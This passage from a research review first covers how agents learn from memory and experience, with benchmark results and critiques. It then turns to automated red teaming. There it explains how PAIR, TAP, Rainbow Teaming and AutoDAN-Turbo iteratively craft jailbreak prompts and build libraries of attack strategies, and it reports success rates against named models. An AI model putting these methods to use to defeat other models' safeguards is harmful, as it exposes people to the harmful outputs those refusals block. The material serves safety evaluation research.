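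Across five tool-use benchmarks, the trained model averaged 58.6, compared with 40.2 before training and 44.7 for the untrained model with Reflexion. However, Agent-World, an earlier method that trains on similar simulated services without recovery skills, reached 53.6. Much of the 18-point gain may therefore come from general practice with tools.

The evidence for the recovery training is clearer in tests with unreliable tools and users, where the model scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 before training and 13.7 with Reflexion. When Dong and colleagues left out the examples that resumed from a mistake, the score on one half of this benchmark fell from 45.9 to 41.3. The skills came partly from the attempts of much larger models, so these results don't show how well Qwen3-8B could have learned from its own experience alone.

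### LifeSkill: training while the agent works

LifeSkill, from *Learning While Acting* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), updates the weights between small batches of tasks instead of finishing all training first. One version of the model, the actor, attempts the tasks, and another, the writer, turns failures into skills. After a failure, the writer proposes several skills and the actor retries the task several times with each. Each skill's score is the share of its retries that succeed, and these scores are used to train the writer. The actor is trained on the successful retries, with the skill text removed.

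In one database task, the agent had to find years with more than five but fewer than ten books. It wrote a query for counts "between 5 and 9", which wrongly includes five. The writer's skill included an instruction to translate such limits into strict inequalities, and the retry succeeded.

Mao and colleagues tested LifeSkill on LifelongAgentBench, a sequence of tasks that use databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). The table gives the percent accuracy of each method with Llama-3.1-8B. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

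| Method | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16 | 44 | 27 |
| ReasoningBank | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| DAPO | 64 | 53 | 28 |
| LifeSkill without training the actor | 79 | 60 | – |
| LifeSkill | 82 | 64 | 32 |

Training the actor, which moves the skills into its weights, added only three or four points. The rest of the gain came from the trained writer and the retries. The scores appear to include retries made after the agent learned it had failed, so LifeSkill should have been compared with plain retrying. More attempts certainly helped, as accuracy on database tasks rose from 25% with one skill and one retry per failure to 82% with four of each.

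The gap between LifeSkill and memory-only agents is also uncertain. In this study, AWM scored 20% on database tasks with four past experiences in the prompt, but Yu and colleagues report 71.6% with the same model, benchmark and number of experiences. The two teams must have set up the tests or the memory differently. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 74% of the database tasks without training, and LifeSkill raised that to 83%.

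The LifeSkill results also show some forgetting. When Mao and colleagues retested the Llama agent on earlier database tasks at the end of the sequence, its accuracy had dropped by 10.4 points to 70.8%. With DAPO, accuracy dropped by only 4.2 points but ended lower, at 60.4%.

### Training a model to write and use memory

Training can make an agent better at tasks, or better at choosing, applying and writing memory entries. Success on a task gives little direct information about how well the agent handles memory. For instance, an agent may succeed despite a useless note, and a note may not become useful until long after it is written.

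*OPD-Evolver* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to train both abilities. Its agent keeps full records, short tips, skills and pieces of code. For each task, it chooses from a list of similar entries, makes an attempt and writes new ones. After every 30 tasks, it merges or deletes entries. The program estimates an entry's value by comparing similar tasks:

average score when the agent chose the entry − average score when the entry was on the list but the agent left it out.

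It then gives less weight to estimates based on few uses. This comparison can be misleading because the agent may tend to choose an entry on easier tasks, a problem that the random selection used by Pham and colleagues avoids.

These values guide a form of training called on-policy distillation. One copy of the model, the student, makes a decision with only the information it would normally have. Another copy, the teacher, also has information that became available later, such as which entries proved valuable. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This trains the student to choose, write and maintain entries, and to solve tasks without them.

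The agent trained on 7,000 tasks from sources separate from the test benchmarks. The next table shows the percentage of InterCode tasks it solved with Qwen3.5-9B. InterCode covers shell commands, security puzzles and database queries. The paper's comparison with GRPO appears to have the shell and database headings swapped, so the table here switches them back.

| Method | Shell | Security | Database |
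|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no memory | 41.5 | 44 | 55.7 |
| Untrained, ReasoningBank | 43.8 | 45 | 58.0 |
| Untrained, MemEvolve (best memory-only method) | 46.0 | 53 | 61.2 |
| GRPO | 47.8 | 58 | 63.7 |
| OPD-Evolver | 49.6 | 57 or 59 | 64.0 |

OPD-Evolver beat every memory-only method, but those methods used an untrained model. It solved four more shell tasks and one more database task than GRPO. On the security puzzles, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report OPD-Evolver's score as 59% in the comparison with GRPO and 57% in the comparison with memory systems, so it may have done slightly better or slightly worse than GRPO. These results are much stronger evidence for training in general than for using this method instead of ordinary reinforcement learning.

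Tests with the smaller Qwen3-4B help separate the two abilities. Adding OPD-Evolver's memory system to the untrained model raised the three scores by only 0.3 to 2 points. The trained agent with memory scored 6 to 8 points higher than the untrained model without it. When the trained model worked without its memory, it kept a gain of about 3 to 4 points, so roughly half of the improvement was in solving tasks and the rest depended on having the memory available. Leaving out the training in how to write memory entries lowered the scores by 2 to 5 points. These results are reasonable evidence that a small model can learn to use memory better, although each difference amounts to only a handful of tasks on the smallest test.

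*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trains memory use more directly. It keeps retrieved trajectories in the prompt during training to test whether the model learns to use past experience on unfamiliar tasks.

SAPO, the method introduced in *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization*, focuses on writing useful skills. The agent makes half of its attempts with the skills it has retrieved and the other half with those skills plus a new one. The difference in average reward between the two halves measures the new skill's contribution. SAPO uses this difference both to decide whether to store the skill and to train the model to write skills. By this measure, skills written by GPT-5.4 added almost nothing on average, because the harmful ones canceled out the helpful ones.

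With Qwen2.5-7B, SAPO completed 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO alone. Training the skill writer accounted for only a small part of the gain, since SAPO still reached 90.2% without it. On WebShop, leaving out that training lowered the success rate from 78.1% to 73.4%. Adding a general-purpose memory system to GRPO lowered its ALFWorld score to 54.7% with one system and 62.5% with another. In a separate run, Qwen3-4B's skills were less useful than GPT-5.4's at first but became about as useful during training.

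## Measuring whether agents improve with experience

*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) points out that an agent that solves 95% of its tasks may have learned nothing from them, because its model may have been able to solve them from the start. A rising score isn't proof of learning either, since the later tasks may be easier. To find out whether experience helped, researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks twice, keeping its memory in one run and wiping it before each task in the other. The gain from experience is the difference between the two scores.

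### Gain over the same agent without memory

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Memory wiped | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Memory helped the agent on the second task, although the agent with memory still did worse there than on the first task, which was easier. A stronger agent might score higher but gain almost nothing from memory, averaging 0.75 with it and 0.74 without.

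A strong agent also has less room to improve. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The agent in the table has a normalized gain of 0.20/0.60, or 33%. The stronger one has 0.01/0.26, or 4%.

A gain shows that the memory helped, but not whether the agent worked out a general rule or just remembered a fact. If people wrote the memory, as with the expert-written skills in SkillsBench, a gain doesn't measure learning from experience.

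### What the two runs must have in common

The runs with and without memory need the same model, tools, tasks and number of attempts. If only the agent with memory can retry, its measured gain includes any improvement that retrying alone would have produced.

The two runs should also use the same task order. Researchers should repeat the comparison with other orders, because when Pham and colleagues built memories from the same tasks in different orders, the memories ranged from helpful to harmful.

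It is easy to give the two agents unequal access to feedback by mistake. Both should receive the same feedback while they work on a task, and the wipe should remove only the record of it. If only the learning agent is told that an answer was wrong, the measured gain includes the value of that information.

Token use is harder to equalize, because an agent with memory uses extra tokens to read and write it. The agent without memory could use those extra tokens for longer reasoning or more attempts. At a minimum, researchers should report how many tokens each run used.

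### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed around this measure of gain. The tasks in the earlier LifelongAgentBench draw on named skills, such as particular database commands, so a strong model that already has those skills may do well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore wanted tasks that depend on information no model could have picked up in training.

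In one of their tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

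The other five tasks involve software engineering, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, forecasting sales and playing poker. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

Asawa and colleagues compared several memory methods with keeping the full history of past interactions in the context window. One method, the notepad, is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. Codex and Claude Code keep one long conversation and compress it when it gets too long. In the table, "gain" means normalized gain, with a 95% confidence interval, and the score is relative to GPT-5.4 without memory.

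| Model | What the agent keeps | Gain, % | Score, % | Cost, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
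| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | 13.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. The scores with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 support this, but the results for gain are less clear. Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the history with Gemini. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, runs a *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard that gives slightly different figures and shows Claude Code level with the full history on gain. The evidence against ACE is stronger, because ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the history and gained less than half as much.

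The final score matters as well as the gain. Sonnet with a notepad had a large gain but a low final score, because it did badly without its notes.

The benchmark has only 301 problems across the six tasks, so an agent's history usually fits in the context window. An agent that has worked for months would have to leave out most of its history, and a memory system might then do better.

Even the best system, Sonnet with its full history, learned little in software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. It learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the radio task, the agent has to list every transmitter it has detected, including those now silent. It can't know about the silent ones without memory, so much of its gain there may come from remembering facts. Agents also tended to hold on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

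### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a team builds chips around an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in the newer version, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter. At the fifth level, it documents the bugs for customers.

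The benchmark tested 17 combinations of model and agent program, all of which kept their memory from one task to the next. In one run, the agent could submit only once per level and received no detailed feedback. In the other, it was told which category of requirement it had failed and could submit once more.

The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run, it finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. Across the 17 systems, the median improvement from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

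These 5.3 points measure the combined effect of feedback and a second submission, not the effect of memory, which the agents had in both runs. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring learning across tasks would require a comparison with agents reset before each task.

The improvement could also be partly due to the judge's errors. The judge agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, but a submission must meet every requirement in a level, and a level has about 27. If the judge wrongly failed 3% of requirements at random, it would reject more than half of all perfect submissions. Its real errors may be less damaging, but a second submission still gives the agent another chance to pass despite them.

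An agent can also score higher because it does more work. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, but its token use more than doubled. One system did slightly worse with the second submission, so scores must vary somewhat between runs, unless the feedback led it to store harmful lessons.

An agent has to pass five levels in a row to complete a task, so the low share of completed tasks doesn't mean that agents got worse as they went along. With one submission, Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels. Among the tasks that reached levels two to five, it passed 62%, 76%, 67% and 80% respectively, though the tasks that reached later levels may have been easier.

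### Learning to start faster

Memory may help an agent reach a result sooner without improving the result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured its effects on both speed and quality. They gave agents series of three to five related machine learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity data from different sources. Each agent usually had 30 minutes per task and could submit several solutions, which the researchers later scored on hidden data. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout the series, while the other started each task afresh.

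They measured efficiency by averaging the best score so far over the whole time budget:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt,

where B is the budget and best(t) is the highest score reached by time t, or zero if the agent has no valid solution yet. Suppose an agent's only solution scores 70. If it submits after 3 of the 30 minutes, U is 63. If it submits after 12 minutes, U is 42, though the final result is the same.

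The table gives the change from keeping the session, in points on a scale of 100.

| Model | Final score after resets | Change in final score | Change in first solution's score | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |

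Efficiency improved for all five models, but only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final score, with a median improvement of 1.3 points. The agents that kept their sessions led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the budget and 1.2 points by the deadline.

Most of the efficiency gain came from a faster start. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its session, enough to explain nearly all of its 21-point gain. When Qin and colleagues counted only improvements after the first valid solution, no agent did better with its old session. The agents apparently learned how to get started, perhaps by reusing code, but not how to search for better solutions.

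Most of these results come from one pair of runs. In three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points, so the smaller gains in the table are uncertain.

The team also tested whether the content of the memory mattered. On the electricity series, every agent started each task in a new session, with written lessons from the same series, lessons from an unrelated series, or none. Relevant lessons gave three of the four models a better first solution than unrelated ones did, but lowered their efficiency. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lesson had a similar effect on the final score. A gain over an empty memory may therefore come partly from having advice in the prompt, even if it is unrelated to the task.

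### Transfer, forgetting and changed rules

A single final score can also hide how an agent's performance changed as it learned. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used process-level evaluation, which tests agents after every update to their memory. The agents traded in a simulated market based on real data. After each of five practice episodes, the researchers froze a copy of the agent's memory and tested the agent with that copy on episodes it hadn't seen.

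The agent practiced in three ways. In the first, it completed five episodes of the same type, then was tested on similar episodes and on ones where the information or the opponents changed. In the second, it learned one type of episode and then three others, to test whether it forgot the first. In the third, the rule it had learned stopped being true after three episodes.

The table shows results relative to an agent that stored nothing, in the benchmark's units. Negative numbers are better in the forgetting column. SkillOpt and SkillBoost are methods that revise written skills.

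| What the agent keeps | Similar episodes | Changed conditions | Forgetting | Adapting to a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history | +0.54 | −0.06 | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Reflections | +0.17 | +0.16 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Rules from single episodes | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | +0.72 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.28 |

SkillOpt improved performance on similar episodes but worsened it under changed conditions. The self-written skills, similarly, worked only on tasks close to the practice ones. After Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the improvements in adapting to a new rule was statistically significant. SkillBoost did best on new episodes, but several of these researchers also developed it, so it needs to be tested on someone else's benchmark.

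The forgetting test also needs a comparison without memory, because even the agent that stored nothing did worse on the retest in 23.6% of cases. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its average loss in those cases was nearly twice as large, which an average over all cases would hide.

Lin and colleagues also switched off each memory at test time. The score fell by 1.24 points without SkillBoost's skill but barely changed without SkillOpt's. This is good evidence that SkillBoost's gain came from the skill itself.

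Keeping the recent history didn't raise the overall score, unlike in Continual Learning Bench, even though it used about four times as many tokens as keeping nothing. The database questions have stable facts that an agent can look up in its history, while a few noisy trading episodes contain less that it can safely reuse.

Choosing updates better might help more than generating more of them. When the agent proposed four new versions of a skill instead of one, the best version improved, but the gap between it and the version the agent chose widened. A stricter check before saving raised the share of accepted updates that helped on new episodes from 9% to 30%, but it also made the agent reject some useful updates. This agrees with Ren's finding that noisy scores make helpful changes hard to identify.

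### What agents choose to remember

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests memory with a stream of grid puzzles. Puzzle types return later in separate conversations with new inputs, so an agent should save work by remembering the rule rather than the old answer. Each wrong answer or extra example uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and failing to solve the puzzle counts as using all 16.

According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, three agent programs running GPT-6 Luna saved almost none of the costs that learning could avoid when they used their usual memory. One of them, hermes-agent, loaded a skill file nearly every time a puzzle type came back, but the files contained only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle type, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of those costs.

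On 46 of the 175 returns in one setting, hermes-agent's memory supplied notes that named the puzzle type. The agent solved 52% of these, compared with 81% of the others. The notes may have misled it, but it may also have written more notes about difficult puzzles.

Finding the right entry was another problem. Lorica describes an agent program that had a rule for every recurring puzzle type but loaded only six memory entries before seeing each puzzle. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped.

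Newer models may be better at deciding what to store. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, in which an agent reviews its past work between sessions and corrects its notes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on this research, describes tests with the game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, mostly plans and tested rules, and won four badges. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so these results don't show how much its memory contributed.

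Anthropic also used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Sonnet 4.6 stored unchecked guesses, while Opus 5 stored tested rules and warnings. 杨 reports that the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from memory. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment, but stronger models often did better with broad goals.

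### Why papers on new methods report larger gains

Papers that introduce a memory method usually report clear improvements. ACE's normalized gain on AppWorld, for example, was about 30%, compared with 8.6% in Continual Learning Bench. Both results could be right, because ACE practised on training tasks before the AppWorld test, while in Continual Learning Bench it had to learn during the test and what it learned could go out of date.

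Other gains are more similar than they look. ReasoningBank's improvement on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash is a normalized gain of about 14%, below the 20% to 25% that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 achieved with their full histories in Continual Learning Bench. However, the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

The choice of baseline probably matters more. Many of the gains in method papers are over an agent with no memory or with a competing memory system. When Asawa and colleagues also compared against an agent with its full history, most of the advantage of the dedicated memory systems disappeared. Guan and colleagues similarly found that self-written skills added nothing on average for agents that already had their history. A memory method can therefore greatly improve on an agent with no memory without improving on one that keeps its full history, at least until that history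 becomes too long. Hippo's largest reported gains came in a sequence of 400 tasks, longer than all of Continual Learning Bench.

The results also depend on the model. In the machine learning tasks, keeping their sessions did not improve the final scores of the two strongest models, perhaps because they already did well without them. But on the database task, newer models benefited more because they took better notes. A stronger model may need less help from memory on familiar work, but make better use of it when the task depends on facts it could only learn while working.

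## Automated red teaming with a growing strategy library: AutoDAN-Turbo

AutoDAN-Turbo, a red-teaming agent from 2024, keeps a library of strategies that have worked against a target model, much as Voyager keeps a library of code. It had far higher attack success rates than earlier methods on most models tested, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the library.

### Red teaming before strategy libraries

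AI companies at first relied on people to write test prompts. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that people can't cover the full range of situations a model might meet. By then, researchers had begun using language models to write the prompts.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which works on one harmful request at a time. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker reads the answer and the judge's score and revises the prompt. With at most 90 attempts per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against the open model Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

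*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which extends PAIR by writing several variations of a prompt at each step and dropping the unpromising ones before sending the rest to the target. TAP succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 48% when it wrote only one variation per step. Dropping the weak variations mainly reduced the number of queries to the target.

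PAIR and TAP start each request with an empty history. If the attacker needs thirty attempts to find an approach that works for one request, it has to find that approach again for the next, even if the two requests are nearly identical.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) does reuse earlier prompts. It fills a grid in which each cell combines a type of harm with a style of attack, both taken from fixed lists. A model adapts a prompt from one cell to fit another, and a judge keeps the new prompt if it draws a more harmful answer than the current prompt does. This worked better than writing each prompt from scratch. However, the grid doesn't record why its prompts worked, and the program can't add styles of attack that aren't on the list.

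### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, define a strategy as text that raises the score when the attacker adds it to a prompt. In outline, the agent finds and uses strategies as follows:

1. The attacker writes a prompt for a harmful request, and the target answers.
2. A scorer, which is another language model, rates the answer.
3. If one attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a summarizer model compares the two and describes what changed. The program adds this description to the library.
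4. Before the next attempt, the program looks up past cases in which the target gave a similar answer, and shows the attacker the strategies that helped most in those cases.

Each part has a counterpart in Reflexion and Voyager.

| | Reflexion | Voyager | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | a rule, tests or the correct answer | a model that checks the game state | a model that scores the target's answer |
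| What the agent stores | why an attempt failed | a program that worked | what raised the score |
| How it finds an entry | uses the latest ones | similar task | similar answer from the target |
| Where the entry helps | the same task | other tasks | other requests |

AutoDAN-Turbo searches its library by the target's answer, whereas ReasoningBank searches by the request. This helps lessons carry over between subjects, because two very different harmful requests can get the same kind of refusal, and AutoDAN-Turbo can then use the same strategy for both.

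The library also has some familiar weaknesses. Two prompts usually differ in several ways, and only one of those differences may matter, so the summarizer's explanation may be wrong, as Reflexion's was in the example of the mug and the desk lamp. The program checks that a strategy isn't already in the library but doesn't test it separately before storing it. The published procedure has no step for deleting strategies.

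### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on the 400 text requests in HarmBench, which cover areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. The agent first learned from 50 other requests and then from the HarmBench requests themselves. The researchers then froze the library for a final, scored run.

AutoDAN-Turbo had an average attack success rate of 57.7% across eight target models. Rainbow Teaming came next with 33.1%, a difference of 24.6 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 74.3% for AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoDAN-Turbo's highest rate was 88.5%, on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. These results used Llama 3 70B as the attacker, but the much smaller Gemma 7B did almost as well, with an average of 56.4%.

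A wider comparison, with Gemma 7B as the attacker, included three Claude models, while the eight targets had included none. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and "plain request" means sending the harmful request unchanged.

| Target | Plain request | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 9.3 | 33.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0 | 35.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8 | 14.5 | 42.6 |
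| Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 9.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

On Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, AutoDAN-Turbo did about as well as the plain request and slightly worse than PAIR, so an average depends heavily on which targets it includes. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 76.2% across all 29 models in the wider comparison, partly because many were easy targets. Zephyr, for example, complied with 65.8% of the plain requests.

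A high success rate also doesn't mean the answers were useful to an attacker. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, so a malicious program counts even if it doesn't run. They chose this rule to measure a model's safety separately from its ability. On StrongREJECT, which takes the quality of the answer into account and runs from 0 to 1, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged only 0.25 and Rainbow Teaming averaged 0.13.

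### Problems with the comparison

HarmBench's rules forbid tuning an attack on the test requests, because an attacker could learn tricks that work only on those. AutoDAN-Turbo built its library partly with requests it was later scored on. When Liu and colleagues tried the finished library on requests from other datasets, the success rate fell by less than 4%, so the overlap probably explains little of the lead. But the new requests may not have been very different, since some came from AdvBench, which Mazeika and colleagues had used as a model for some of HarmBench's requests.

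The grading in the wider comparison may have been more lenient for AutoDAN-Turbo than for the other methods. A quarter of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text, and HarmBench counts these as successes only if a program finds the actual text in the answer. None of the 16 other methods scored above 75% on any model, as one would expect if small models can't reproduce those texts, but AutoDAN-Turbo scored 100% on Orca 2 7B, a small open model. Liu and colleagues describe grading the answers with HarmBench's language-model judge. They may have used it for the copyright requests too, which would have made those requests much easier to pass.

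In another experiment, each method had the same number of attempts while AutoDAN-Turbo was still building its library. The table shows the average success rate across seven targets, in percent.

| Attempts per request | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| 25 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| 125 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 52.5 |

Taken at face value, this is good evidence that the library helps. All three methods start at a similar level, but only the one with memory keeps improving, much as Reflexion did in ALFWorld.

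The scores for PAIR and TAP raise doubts, however. Neither method gained any successes on any target between 25 and 125 attempts. On the four targets that also appear in the wider comparison, their final scores match those listed there exactly. Yet PAIR's score on Llama 2 70B is 14.5% in both comparisons and 6.9% in the main results. Liu and colleagues may have reused some earlier scores instead of running the other methods for longer.

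Once the library was complete, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries for each success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo's average leaves out the many queries used to build the library. The averages also cover only successful attacks, and the methods succeeded on different requests.

All these results compare AutoDAN-Turbo only with other attacks, which differ from it in more than the lack of a library.

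### How well the library transfers

Liu and colleagues also built a library of 21 strategies by having Llama 2 7B attack itself. They then gave the library to other attackers and used it on other targets. The next table shows some of the success rates, in percent. The last column shows results when the agent could add strategies while attacking the new target.

| Target | Llama 2 7B attacks | Llama 3 70B attacks | Llama 3 70B attacks, library updated |
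|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.4 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.3 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0 | 64.4 | 65.9 |

The original attacker did better on every new target than on Llama 2 7B, the model it had learned from. This suggests that the strategies weren't specific to one model. It doesn't mean that they suited the new targets better, because Llama 2 7B was also one of the hardest targets in the main results.

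Updating the library raised the success rate by an average of only about 2 points across the 42 combinations with a new attacker. The largest gain was 4.9 points, from 40.0% to 44.9%, when Llama 2 13B attacked Llama 3 8B. On the same target, replacing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3 70B as the attacker raised the rate by 17.8 points without any change to the library. When Llama 2 7B remained the attacker, it added no strategies on any target, so the library seems to stop growing once an attacker has found all the strategies it can.

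A larger library made only a modest difference. With the 21 borrowed strategies, Llama 3 70B averaged 49.7% across the seven targets. In the main experiment, it averaged 53.3% on the same targets with a library of 56 strategies it built itself. Perhaps a few general strategies provide most of the benefit, but these experiments can't rule out that a strong attacker would do nearly as well with no library.

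The library can also hold human-written strategies, and later work extended this idea with agents that combine existing attack methods. Adding seven strategies from academic papers to the library raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4% with Llama 3 70B as the attacker. With Gemma 7B, the reported rise was from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the main results list 83.8% for Gemma without the added strategies, so they didn't help Gemma if that figure is correct.

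### How judge errors change a success rate

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. TAP scored 84% on GPT-4 Turbo in its own paper and 35.8% in the main AutoDAN-Turbo results, which used different requests and a different judge. Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for Rainbow Teaming, but they measured the share of prompts in the finished grid that worked, after the program had replaced many weaker ones.

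The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a 2026 study of attack success rates, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Llama 2 when the judge looked for keywords, 60% when it was a trained classifier, and 8% when it was a Qwen3 model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors affect a score. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the judge grades one answer per request, the expected score is

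TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model, the judge recognizes 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although the attack works equally often on both.

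The judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add meaningless strings to the prompt, which may make the target write confused answers that a judge wrongly labels as harmful. Using the same judge for every method therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

AutoDAN-Turbo's scores probably include some false successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the HarmBench judge with human verdicts on 596 answers. The judge recognized 97.4% of the real successes, but only 83.5% of the answers it accepted were real successes, so it counted about 17% more than people did. If it overcounted AutoDAN-Turbo's successes by the same proportion, the method's average of 57.7% would fall to just under 50%. Such errors matter even more for low scores, such as the 3.0% on Claude 2, which amounts to only 12 requests. A few errors could account for much of that score.

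Other judges miss many successes. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often but wrongly accepted 16% of the failures. Chao and colleagues considered false successes the worse error, so they chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier that wrongly accepted only 7% of the failures but missed 47% of the successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests newer models, used three automated evaluators together. The combination wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the scores may make models look safer than they are.

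### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

When an attack stops at the first answer the judge accepts, each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a harmless answer by mistake. If the judge had a 7% chance of error on each answer and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept at least one of 30 harmless answers about 89% of the time, though real errors are unlikely to be independent. AutoDAN-Turbo is partly protected from this problem because one model decides when to stop and another grades the result.

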